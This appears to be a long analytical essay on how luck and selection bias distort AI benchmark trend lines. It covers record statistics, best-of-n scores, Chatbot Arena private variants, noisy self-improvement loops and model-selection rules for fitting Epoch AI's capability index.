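Widening noise can bias the slope more than a rising cadence, because it increases both b and K. At 20 contenders a year, doubling the standard deviation from 2 points to 4 raises the excess from 1.6 points to 5.0. If this happened gradually over two years, it would add about 1.7 points a year to the slope, or 12%. METR's time-horizon estimates are at risk of this bias because they become less certain as models outgrow the available tasks.

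Krug studies the case where noise widens but there is no underlying progress. If the width of normal or exponential noise grows as a power of the number of observations n, the number of records grows roughly as (ln n)² instead of ln n. Narrowing noise makes records rarer.

On an ordinary benchmark, the noise widens until scores reach 50% and narrows afterwards. For example, a test might have 500 tasks, with half of the variance model-specific. With 20 contenders a year and 14 points of progress, the excess would be about 0.4 points at a score of 10%, 1.0 at 50% and 0.2 at 95%. The trend line would then be about 2% too steep below 50% and about 2% too flat above it.

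Other changes also flatten the line. A falling cadence lowers the excess, as does adding tasks or running each one more often, provided the noisier scores come first in the series. If progress speeds up, old records fall further behind and K shrinks. Doubling progress from 14 points a year to 28 cuts the excess from 1.6 points to 0.8.

A slowdown has the reverse effect. If progress halves to seven points a year, the excess gradually rises to 2.5 points. In the eight months after the change, the true trend would rise by 4.7 points and the expected top score by 5.6. A line through records therefore understates both speedups and slowdowns, but only until the excess stops changing.

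### Scores that are not independent

These calculations assume that each model's noise is independent of the others', but real measurements often come in related groups. Schmittmann and Zia became interested in records because the area around Roanoke, Virginia, broke its record high on five of nine consecutive days in late 1998. With 64 years of local measurements, each day had only about a 1 in 65 chance of a new record in a stable climate. But warm days tend to cluster, so five records in one spell are much weaker evidence of a change than five on unrelated days.

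Several releases from one company can likewise share a prompt format or a set of tools that suits the benchmark. A short-lived correlation of this kind matters little in a long series. Godrèche and colleagues expect weakly correlated series to behave much like independent ones in the long run, but strongly correlated series do not.

In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus a random jump. Even with no average drift, 100 jumps produce about 11 records, twice as many as 100 independent observations. Progress in AI could have such a component, since each model builds on earlier ones and some steps are larger than others. Records from this component would reflect real changes in ability, so a correction for luck should leave them in place.

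Edery, Kostinski and colleagues (2013), in *Record-breaking statistics for random walks in the presence of measurement error*, added measurement noise to simulated random walks. The noise created false records and raised the record count by a roughly constant factor, but the count still grew as the square root of the number of steps. They compared each noisy new reading with the highest true position so far. On a leaderboard the old record is noisy too, which makes it harder to beat, so the size of their effect does not apply directly.

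Rounding works in the other direction. A benchmark with 50 tasks and one run per task can only produce scores in multiples of two points, so many models tie, and a tie does not count as a record. Wergen describes the same problem in US temperature data, where measuring in whole degrees Fahrenheit noticeably changed the number of records. On a small benchmark, a low share of records may be partly due to rounding, in which case it would exaggerate the excess.

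### Athletes and chance

Athletics records can advance even when athletes improve little. Gembris, Taylor and Suter (2007), in *Evolution of Athletic Records*, examined German championships and world records. They estimated the average and spread of performances in each event and calculated how much the best result would improve if the athletes' abilities never changed. They counted an event as improving only if its records advanced by more than this.

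For world records, only 20 to 50% of the disciplines passed the test, but failing it does not prove that athletes stopped improving. A modest improvement can be too small to separate from chance, particularly in a short series of results. News coverage of an earlier paper by the same group drew a stronger conclusion, as in Scientific American's *Chance—Not Improved Skills—Explains Recent Record-Breaking in Sports*.

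Where the group did find a change, it was often sudden. Wergen notes that the 5,000 and 10,000 metre records improved drastically after athletes began blood doping with erythropoietin, while throwers set almost no new records once laboratories could detect anabolic drugs. A straight line fitted to either series would not show these sudden changes.

The same test would easily detect progress in the AI example. The trend rises 42 points in three years, or 21 standard deviations of the noise, while the best of sixty equally good models would score only about 2.3 standard deviations above their average. A few percent of the slope is in doubt for a trend like this, whereas in many athletic events it is unclear whether there is a trend at all.

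### Temperature records

Weather data provide a better test of the linear drift model because they include ordinary measurements as well as records. Wergen, Hense and Krug (2012), in *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures*, analysed monthly averages from 1,217 US weather stations between 1960 and 2010. Temperatures rose by about 0.018°C a year, while the standard deviation around the trend stayed near 1.9°C.

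Between 2000 and 2010, the stations recorded 1.52 times as many hot records and 0.48 times as many cold records as a stable climate would produce. The linear drift model with normal noise predicted 1.44 and 0.50, well within its margin of error. An earlier analysis of daily temperatures from US stations found no significant effect. The climate was the same, but daily temperatures vary by around 5°C, and averaging over a month removes much of that variation.

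These series are still in the early rise. At this rate of warming, the trend would take more than two centuries to rise by 2.3 standard deviations. It rose about 0.9°C over the 50 years of data, while chance alone would put a station's average hot record 4.2°C above the mean. A line fitted to the hot records would therefore mostly reflect chance, even though the warming is real.

The model predicted the number of records better than it predicted their height. Wergen and colleagues also studied daily maximum temperatures in Europe from 1980 to 2010. In summer, hot records were more extreme than cold ones by about the amount the model predicted. In winter, cold records were more extreme because winter temperatures have a long lower tail. Over the whole year, hot and cold records looked almost equally extreme.

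Benchmark noise can be lopsided, especially near 100%, where a score has more room to fall than to rise. The formula for the excess depends on the upper tail of the noise, so its result is less certain than a count of the records. An analyst who knows how many contenders there were can easily get that count and use it to check a published trend.

### What records alone can hide

The widest comparison is *On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017), which covers 5,278 records in 171 series from fields such as athletics, video games, bacterial evolution, computing power and giant pumpkins. Technology improved fastest and tended to accelerate, while sports improved slowest.

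A model with no progress and a constant number of attempts matched almost none of the series, partly because the group included only series with at least ten records. Without progress, it takes about 12,000 independent attempts to produce an average of ten records, so most stagnant series would never have qualified.

Berdahl and colleagues also tested Yang's idea that a growing population explains the records. The idea implies that the waiting times between records follow an exponential distribution, which they could not reject for about two thirds of the series. But the fitted growth rates were at most 0.8%, which they considered too low for population growth to be the whole explanation. A model can thus fit record dates well even when it leaves out much of what produced the records.

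Marathon results show more directly that a record can keep improving while the typical elite runner gets slower. The course record of the New York City Marathon fell by 15% in its first five years and by only another 5% in the next 40, so a chart of records shows rapid improvement and then almost none. The times of the top 100 finishers also improved quickly in the early 1980s and drew closer together, but after 1983 both their average and their spread began to increase, while the record still edged down.

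As the top 100 spread out, fewer runners are likely to be close enough to the winner to have a real chance, so the effective number of contenders probably falls. Someone who saw only the course records could not tell whether this had happened, and so could not estimate how the excess due to luck had changed.

The runners are not independent draws either, since about 14% of each year's top 100 had also finished in the top 100 the year before. In the women's pole vault, four athletes set 48 of the 55 records. A few companies likewise account for many AI records, and how well one company's models do can affect a long stretch of the trend line.

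Steady improvement and widening variation can also produce very similar sequences of records. Berdahl and colleagues suggest that the timing of successive records might distinguish the two, but they consider this difficult when the failed attempts are missing. On an AI benchmark, the failed attempts are the contenders that did not set a record. We can use their scores to check whether the whole field has moved up or only spread out, and count them to check whether attempts have become more or less frequent.

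## Scores that are already the best of several

A developer may run a model ten times on a benchmark, or try ten different prompts, and publish only the highest score. This is a *best-of-n score*, the highest result from n runs, settings or variants, reported alone. Choosing the highest result favors lucky ones, so the score tends to be inflated by luck even before anyone compares it with another model's score.

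### The expected maximum of n draws

Suppose n attempts all have the same true score, and each has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ. Measured in units of σ, the highest noise is below x only if all n values are below x, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating gives the probability density of the maximum, and averaging x over that density gives its expected value,

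M = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

where φ is the normal density. John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a more general version of this integral and shows how to evaluate it numerically. This is the same M as in the noise-share formula, with attempts in place of models.

| Attempts (n) | Expected maximum, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
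| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Many papers approximate the expected maximum of n standard normal draws as √(2 ln n), which is much too high when n is small. For four attempts it gives 1.67, while the correct value is 1.03, as Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*.

Here σ includes only the noise that varies between attempts. If the attempts are reruns on the same tasks, σ excludes luck in the choice of tasks.

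If every developer publishes the best of the same number of runs, the selection raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. For example, if the standard deviation between runs is one point and true scores rise ten points a year, publishing the best of five runs makes the line 1.16 points too high, so it reaches any given score about six weeks too early. But if developers published single runs at first and the best of 20 runs four years later, the upward bias would grow by 1.87 points. The slope would be almost 0.5 points a year too steep, an error of about 5%. On a benchmark where true scores rose only two points a year, the same change would make the slope 23% too steep.

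Unpublished runs raise the top score in the same way as extra models. If twenty equally good models each publish one run, the top score is the highest of 20 draws and is on average 1.87σ too high. If each model's developer publishes the best of ten runs, the top score is the highest of 200 draws and is on average 2.75σ too high.

With the Gumbel noise of the linear drift model, a best-of-n score has exactly the same distribution as a single score shifted up by b ln n. If n is the same for all models, new releases set records just as often as they would with single runs, so nobody could tell from counting records that the scores are best-of-n.

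### Lucky runs, better settings and products that vote

A best-of-n score overstates ability in some cases and not in others, depending on how the developer chose the winner. Take a model that has a 60% chance of answering any yes-or-no question correctly, independently on each attempt. On a benchmark of 500 such questions, five attempts at each question can lead to very different scores:

| What the developer reports | Expected score | Expected score on new questions |
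|---|---|---|
| One run | 60% | 60% |
| The luckiest of five complete runs | 62.5% | 60% |
| The majority answer out of five | 68% | 68% |
| Questions with at least one right answer out of five | 99% | 60%, unless the user can check answers |

Reporting the best of five runs adds 2.5 points to the score (the run noise of 2.2 points times 1.16). This gain comes entirely from selecting on noise, so a sixth run would not be expected to reproduce it.

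The majority vote is different because it never uses the answer key. A product that samples five answers and returns the most common one will do just as well on questions that nobody has answered yet. Its true score is the full 68%, and a trend line should use that score even though each answer takes five times as much computing. The same goes for "Pro" versions of models that spend more computing on each answer.

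Reaching the 99% in the last row requires knowing which answers are right. That figure is a realistic measure of ability only where the user has another way to check answers, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

Developers also try prompts, tools or model variants that really differ in quality, so the best score reflects both luck and real improvement. As in a comparison between models, the noise share of the winner's lead over the average attempt is luck. The rest is a real gain, provided users get the winning variant or can choose the winning setting.

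### The highest-score rule in ECI

When a model has several scores on one benchmark, from different levels of thinking effort or different inference providers (the companies whose servers run the model), Epoch AI uses the highest in its Epoch Capabilities Index, to capture the upper end of the model's capabilities. It treats scores as belonging to the same model only if the model name and release date match, so versions of GPT-4o from different days count as different models.

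There are good reasons to take the maximum score. Models often solve more tasks with longer reasoning, and users can usually choose its length. Averaging over settings would lower a model's score just because its developer also offered a cheap, fast mode. A provider may also run a model badly, and taking the maximum keeps the resulting low scores out of the index.

The rule's upward bias depends on how close the best settings are in true score. Suppose each setting's score has independent noise of 1.3 points. If two settings are equally good, the higher score is on average 0.7 points above their true score. If one is truly three points better, the higher score is on average only 0.04 points above that setting's true score. The rule therefore adds almost no bias when more thinking clearly helps, and most of its bias comes from cases where the setting makes little difference.

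Combining many benchmarks doesn't remove this bias. Suppose a model has two equally good settings and two points of independent noise on each of ten benchmarks. The average for a single setting has only 0.6 points of noise, because good and bad luck largely cancel. Taking the higher score on each benchmark adds an expected 1.1 points, and averaging doesn't reduce this because the bias is in the same direction on every benchmark. The winning setting may also differ between benchmarks, in which case no single setting achieved the combined result.

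The rule could also affect the slope. Few models released in 2023 offered a choice of thinking effort, but many recent ones do. If the typical model went from one setting to three equally good ones over three years, and scores had two points of noise, the boost from luck would grow by 1.7 benchmark points, or almost 0.6 a year. The real effect is probably much smaller, because the settings tend to differ in quality.

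Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself and takes scores for another 32 from outside leaderboards. For the other 14, it uses scores reported by developers, each of which may already be the best of several runs. Most of these 14 are older tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K, so any such selection would mainly raise the early part of the series and make the trend too flat.

For the index, Epoch AI also rescales benchmarks with known errors so that the highest achievable score becomes 100%. It found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, a set of difficult mathematics problems, so it divides those scores by 0.57. This multiplies the noise, and any bias from picking the highest score, by 1.75.

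### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute over best-of-n scores concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some companies tested many unreleased variants on the site and published only one. Between January and March 2025, they collected 5,864 contests and asked the unnamed models who had built them. They traced 27 private variants to Meta, all from the weeks before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. The later conference version adds that the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which took second place. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models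 compete on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this.

They also simulated how much a company could gain. Their summary gives a rise of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text of the revised paper gives about 50 points from testing 20. According to the table of expected maxima, the first gain requires the measured ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second requires 27.

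The operators objected to this in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, arguing that the chosen variance determined the whole result and that the simulation mixed real differences between variants with sampling noise. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the gain from selection alone at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. It added that helping companies find their best model is part of what a good benchmark does.

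The two sides nearly agree about identical variants. Singh and colleagues calculate that the noise in a rating from v votes has a standard deviation of about 347/√v points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. For 50 identical variants they calculate a gain of 17.7 points, but they approximate the multiplier as √(2 ln n). The exact multiplier of 2.25 gives 14.3 points, only slightly more than the operators' figure of 11. A model with a 14-point lead wins 52% of contests.

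The argument is really about how much the variants differ. The noise-share formula gives these results for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each:

| Standard deviation of true ratings | Total gain over the average variant | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 5 | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| 10 | 27 | 19 | 8 |
| 20 | 47 | 43 | 4 |

As the variants differ more, the total gain grows but the part due to luck shrinks. Singh and colleagues are right that private testing can raise a company's rating by far more than 11 points, which matters for fairness if some competitors test only one variant. But they describe the whole gain as bias, and note that it would remain even with unlimited votes. For a trend line meant to track the best true score, only the part due to luck is bias, and the operators are right that this part is small.

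Two live experiments give some idea of the spread. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points, so identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Two variants of a larger Cohere model, both strong candidates for release, were rated 1059 and 1097. That gap is about twice its standard error, which suggests a real difference, but one pair is not enough to estimate how much variants usually differ.

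Even a real difference in Arena scores may not reflect a difference in general ability. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on 70% Arena data instead of none, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that resembles the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Correcting for luck also doesn't help if the winning variant isn't the one that users receive. According to The Decoder, Meta acknowledged that it had entered a Llama 4 chatbot optimized for the benchmark, and the unoptimized model did significantly worse when Meta submitted it.

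The bias also shrinks as new votes arrive, because those votes played no part in the selection. If a rating combines 3,000 votes from before the release with 2,000 from after it, three fifths of the original bias remains, or about 9 of the 14 points for identical variants. LMArena said that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's rating would be marked as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. An analyst can reduce the bias further by using current ratings instead of those from each model's launch.

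It is unknown whether private testing changed the slope of the Arena's trend. The answer depends on how the number of variants per release changed over the years, but the contests that Singh and colleagues collected cover only three months.

### Scores tuned on the test

Researchers were already concerned about unreported attempts when most of them trained their own models. Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that papers report the expected best validation score for each number of training settings tried, instead of a single maximum, so that readers could compare two methods at equal effort. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the 2019 paper's estimator of this expected score was biased and derived an unbiased one.

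In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) changed one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each, to see where the differences between runs came from. They found that the sample of data mattered more than the model's random starting values or the order of the training examples.

Today a developer is more likely to search over prompts and agent programs than over training runs. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the resulting bias in a simulation where all the candidates were equally good, with a true score of about 59.6% on tests of 500 questions. They reported the highest score from one system's candidates and compared it with the highest from a rival system that had three candidates:

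| Candidates tried | Excess of the best score (points) | Chance of beating the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 48% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 62% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 76% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 86% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 94% |

These results agree well with the expected maxima. Because all the candidates are tested on the same questions, each has about 1.9 points of independent noise, and the multipliers then give an expected excess of 1.6 points for three candidates, 3.0 for ten and 4.3 for 50. The last column shows that the system with 50 candidates nearly always wins although it is no better, so extra effort alone can easily create a record.

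Zhang and colleagues also tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The winning prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning method. Luck explains only part of this gap. The reference is an average that weights the candidate prompts almost equally (a prompt scoring ten points higher than another gets only about a tenth more weight), so the winning score looks inflated even when the prompt really is better than the others.

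Another of their comparisons gives a cleaner estimate because it splits the questions in half, as Xu and colleagues did. In all four combinations of subject and tuning method, the highest score on the full set was 0.7 to 0.9 points above the average held-out score. Even this gap slightly overstates the effect of luck, because choosing the best prompt is less reliable with only half the questions.

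### Loops that keep a change only if it scores higher

Some AI systems now improve themselves by trial and error. A language model proposes a change to its own instructions or tools, tests the new version on a fixed set of tasks, and keeps it if the score goes up. The current version's score is therefore a running maximum, like the record line on a chart.

Suppose a change has a true effect d, and the measured gain has normal noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The loop accepts the change only if d plus the noise is above zero, so an accepted change has noise greater than −d. The average of that part of the normal distribution is

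expected overstatement = σ φ(d/σ) / Φ(d/σ).

| True effect of the change | Chance of acceptance | Overstatement if accepted |
|---|---|---|
| −2σ | 2% | 2.37σ |
| −σ | 16% | 1.53σ |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80σ |
| +σ | 84% | 0.29σ |
| +2σ | 98% | 0.06σ |

A harmful change needs a lot of luck to pass, so the measured benefit of the few that do is greatly overstated. Accepted changes are therefore overstated most when most proposals are harmful, which Hu and Tang found is usually the case. In their experiments, small Qwen models rewrote their own one-sentence instructions. The first rewrite often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites were improvements.

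In theory, the loop should then accept a change only if its measured gain exceeds a margin. If the true effects of proposals are normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the noise is independent with standard deviation σ, the best margin for a single decision is −μσ²/s². For example, if proposals lower the score by two points on average, with a standard deviation of two points, and the noise has a standard deviation of four points, a change should have to gain more than eight points.

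Hu and Tang tested the loops in a study whose design they fixed in advance, with eight runs for each of four combinations of model and task. They scored the final instructions on 600 tasks the loop had never used. When the loop chose among changes using only 16 tasks, its own final score was 13 to 20 points too high. With 256 tasks, it was 1 to 5 points too high. In the smaller model's 16-task runs on Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points while its accuracy on unseen tasks fell by 0.6 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

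The formula does not describe every step in such a loop, because the loop reuses the same tasks. Once a lucky version is in place, later versions have to beat its inflated score. With 16 tasks, changes that replaced an earlier winner overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 under the model that assumes fresh tasks. This may explain why stricter acceptance rules did not help over whole runs. With 16 tasks, runs that used a threshold calculated from earlier experiments ended 2.1 points below the simple loop in true accuracy, and runs that confirmed each winner on a second set of tasks ended 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant.

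The same inflation appeared in GEPA, a widely used program for optimizing prompts. With 16 validation tasks, GEPA's own scores showed a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, a question-classification test, but the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, they showed a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. With 256 tasks, the measured and real gains differed by at most three points.

GEPA's published results come from separate test tasks, so these errors do not affect them. The errors would affect scores reported by a developer who tuned an agent on a public benchmark and tested it on the same tasks. Hu and Tang found that a small set of unused tasks was enough to remove the average error. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 such tasks reduced the typical error in the loop's reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, and the reported gain was then as likely to be too low as too high.

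## Choosing which models enter the fit

Even with a single score for each model, an analyst has to decide which models to fit. One option is to fit only the record-setting models. Other reasonable choices, applied to the same published data, change the fitted rate of progress by a fifth and move a forecast date by four months.

### Six selection rules

| Rule | What decides whether a model enters | Target it suits best |
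|---|---|---|
| Records only | Its measured score, luck included | Best true score, after a correction for luck |
| Top k at release | Its measured score, less strictly | Best true score, roughly |
| Named flagships | The product's name and the analyst's list of companies | Typical flagship |
| Records carried forward daily | Its measured score | Highest reported score |
| Records interpolated daily | Its measured score | Best true score, after a correction for luck |
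| All releases | What developers release and evaluators test | None of the three |

The records-only rule is popular because it is simple and needs no judgement about which companies matter. Ho and colleagues used it to fit a trend line, which they extended three years ahead for their forecast. On their scale, which differs from the ECI's, the records rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

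A top-k rule keeps every model that ranked among the best k at its release. If k is three, a strong model that places second because of bad luck still enters the fit. The resulting line is lower than the records line, partly because good luck inflates its scores less and partly because it includes models that really are weaker than the best one.

Choosing flagships by name keeps the noise in an outside evaluator's test from influencing the selection. GPT-5.1 is in OpenAI's numbered series whether it scores well or badly. Some selection on scores may remain, because a company sees its own test results before it decides which models to release and what to call them. The analyst should choose the companies and decide which variants count before looking at the scores.

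Using all releases avoids selecting for luck, but the line then depends on how many weak models are in the data. On 18 September 2024, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Coder in six sizes, with ECI values from 87 to 119, when the best model scored 137. Six low points near the start of a series make the line steeper without any change at the frontier. The index also does not cover every release, because Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model and concentrates on models that might be at the frontier.

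### Daily series

Two of the rules turn the records into a daily series. Carrying the best score forward gives the running maximum, which is the right series for someone betting on a leaderboard.

A line fitted only to the records overestimates the running maximum, which stays flat after each record while the line keeps rising. Between the first reasoning-model record in September 2024 and the one in June 2026, the line through the ECI records was on average 1.1 points above the running maximum, or about four weeks of progress.

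The carried-forward series has a different problem when the aim is to measure progress in ability. Suppose the best models inside companies improve steadily by 14 points a year, there is no noise, and a new one comes out every six months. Just before each release, the public record is seven points behind, and on average it is 3.5 points behind. With monthly releases the average lag is only 0.6 points. If releases went from twice a year to monthly over two years, the carried-forward series would gain an extra 2.9 points, or about 1.5 a year, although the companies' progress had not changed. (The highest public score really would have risen faster, so a bettor should keep the extra points.)

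Interpolation solves this by joining successive records with straight lines. In the noise-free example, every record lies on the true trend, so the lines between them do too. Interpolation also gives each day equal weight, so a month with four records counts no more than a month with one.

But the interpolated series passes through every record at its measured score, so it keeps the luck in those scores. In the earlier example of six equally good models, the records were 69, 71 and 72, at the first, second and fourth releases. Interpolation adds a value of 71.5 at the third. The true rate of improvement is zero, but a line through these four values rises by 0.95 points per release, compared with 0.93 for the three records alone. Interpolation also can't remove the extra luck that comes from having more contenders, because that luck raises the records themselves.

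### Epoch AI's study of acceleration

Epoch AI tried four of these rules in its April 2026 study of whether AI progress had sped up. The study used four measures of capability:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

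Epoch AI prepared the data for each measure in four ways: the usual selection of models that set a record on release, a selection of named releases, the highest score to date on each day, and a daily interpolated series. The named releases were the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants.

It then fitted eight curves to each version, where y is the score and t is the number of years since the first observation:

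| Curve | Form |
|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

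A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI compared the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. In this *expanding-window* test, it fitted each curve to an early part of the series, such as the ECI up to June 2024, and predicted the rest. It then added one observation to the early part and repeated the process. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the root mean square error over the following six months.

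To test how secure the winning curve's lead was, Epoch AI repeated the comparison, leaving out either a single observation or a continuous tenth of the daily series each time. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials among the best performers.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On those three, the reasoning split performed best, with a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. Several other accelerating curves also performed well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

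A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 scores best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because recent training has not focused on working without tools and in as few attempts as WeirdML allows. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

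These conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data, but three of the four use the same records, so the agreement is weaker evidence against luck than it seems. The named releases are a better check because they enter the fit whatever their scores, and they also show the acceleration. In addition, the slope errors that luck plausibly causes on the ECI are far too small to double or triple a rate of progress.

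However, the expanding-window test would not reveal a level bias. A curve fitted to lucky records is tested on later records that are also lucky, so if the luck is the same throughout, the predictions can be accurate even though the whole curve is too high.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data up to December 2025, fitted two connected lines to the 17 models that had held the top ECI score. The rate rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, with the break in April 2024. Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty by resampling the models with replacement and selecting the frontier models again each time. The 90% intervals were 6 to 11 points a year before the break and 13 to 18 after it.

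Picking the frontier again in each resample is good practice because any one model is missing from about 37% of the resamples, and the line is then fitted without it. The intervals therefore reflect how much the slope depends on particular models. But every resample reuses the same measured scores, so a score that was inflated by luck stays equally inflated in every resample that includes it.

### Fitting the ECI in several ways

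The data Epoch AI published with its trend chart, as of 1 September 2026, are enough to compare the rules directly. The table lists the 13 records of the reasoning era and OpenAI's eight main numbered releases from o1 onward.

| Release date | Model | ECI | Record | OpenAI mainline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | 136.64 | yes | |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | 142.67 | yes | yes |
| 31 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.63 | yes | |
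| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | 147.06 | yes | yes |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | 147.51 | yes | |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | yes | yes |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | yes | |
| 13 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 149.63 | | yes |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 | yes | |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | yes | |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 153.31 | | yes |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 | yes | |
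| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | yes | |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 156.49 | | yes |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | yes | |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 158.67 | | yes |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | yes | |
| 9 Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.06 | | yes |

A least-squares line always passes through the average date and the average score. The 13 records have an average date of 5 September 2025 and an average score of 151.2, and their line rises 14.2 points a year. It therefore takes another 16 months to rise 18.8 points to 170, which it reaches at the start of January 2027. The mainline releases have an average date of 31 October 2025 and an average score of 152.4. Their line rises 11.5 points a year and reaches 170 in the middle of May 2027.

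The other rules give these results:

| Models in the fit | Points a year | Line reaches 170 |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 records | 14.2 | 2 January 2027 |
| Records from o1 onward | 13.9 | 10 January 2027 |
| All records, interpolated daily to the last one | 13.9 | 11 January 2027 |
| All records, carried forward daily to 1 September 2026 | 14.5 | 19 January 2027 |
| Top three at release, from o1 onward (25 models) | 13.8 | 8 February 2027 |
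| Claude Opus, from Opus 4 to Opus 5 (7 models) | 16.0 | 16 February 2027 |
| OpenAI mainline, from o1 to GPT-5.6 Sol (8 models) | 11.5 | 14 May 2027 |

When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. With that conversion, fitting the record scores implies a doubling every 4.2 months, and fitting OpenAI's mainline models implies a doubling every 5.2 months.

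The top-three rule gives almost the same slope as the records from o1 onward, but its line is about a point lower. The choice of company matters much more. The Claude Opus line is steeper than the records line, so a fit to flagships isn't always the cautious option. Opus 4 was four points behind the record when it came out in May 2025, and Opus 5 was less than one point behind in July 2026. A company that is catching up improves faster than the frontier, and it can keep up that pace indefinitely only if it takes the lead and the frontier speeds up.

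A recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, reports that when each company's best models are viewed separately, the 2024 speed-up appears at OpenAI but not at Anthropic. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled only in late 2025. OpenAI held the lead in between, so a line through the records mostly showed OpenAI's progress. In the table above, ten of the 13 records are OpenAI's, two are Google DeepMind's, and the last is Anthropic's.

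Smaller decisions about which models count as mainline have little effect here. For example, adding GPT-5.3 Codex, which an analyst might reasonably include, raises the OpenAI slope only from 11.5 to 11.6.

### Why the records rise faster than OpenAI's mainline

The difference between 14.2 and 11.5 points a year is too large to blame on luck alone. Changing the list of models one step at a time helps to locate it:

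| Step | Points a year after the step | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start with all 13 records | 14.2 | |
| Drop o1-mini, so that both series start with o1 | 13.9 | −0.3 |
| Remove OpenAI's "Pro" variants and pick the records again | 12.6 | −1.3 |
| Remove Claude Fable 5 | 11.8 | −0.8 |
| Switch to OpenAI's mainline releases up to GPT-5.5 | 11.0 | −0.8 |
| Add GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.5 | +0.5 |

OpenAI's more expensive Pro variants are clearly a major cause, though another order would divide the total somewhat differently. Three of the last five records are OpenAI Pro models, compared with none of the first four.

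Pro versions also increased their lead over the standard versions, from 0.5 points for o3-pro in June 2025 to 3.0 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. The Pro version scored higher in all five pairs, so the extra compute probably explains most of the lead.

Those 1.3 points a year are an error if the line is meant to track the typical flagship, because a switch from standard to premium products would look like faster progress. A line for the best true score should include them, since anyone willing to pay can use the Pro models.

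The time period also affects the slopes, by more than the first step suggests. If both series start with GPT-5 in August 2025, the records rise by 16.7 points a year and the mainline releases by 13.5. Both slopes are higher than before, and the gap between them is slightly wider.

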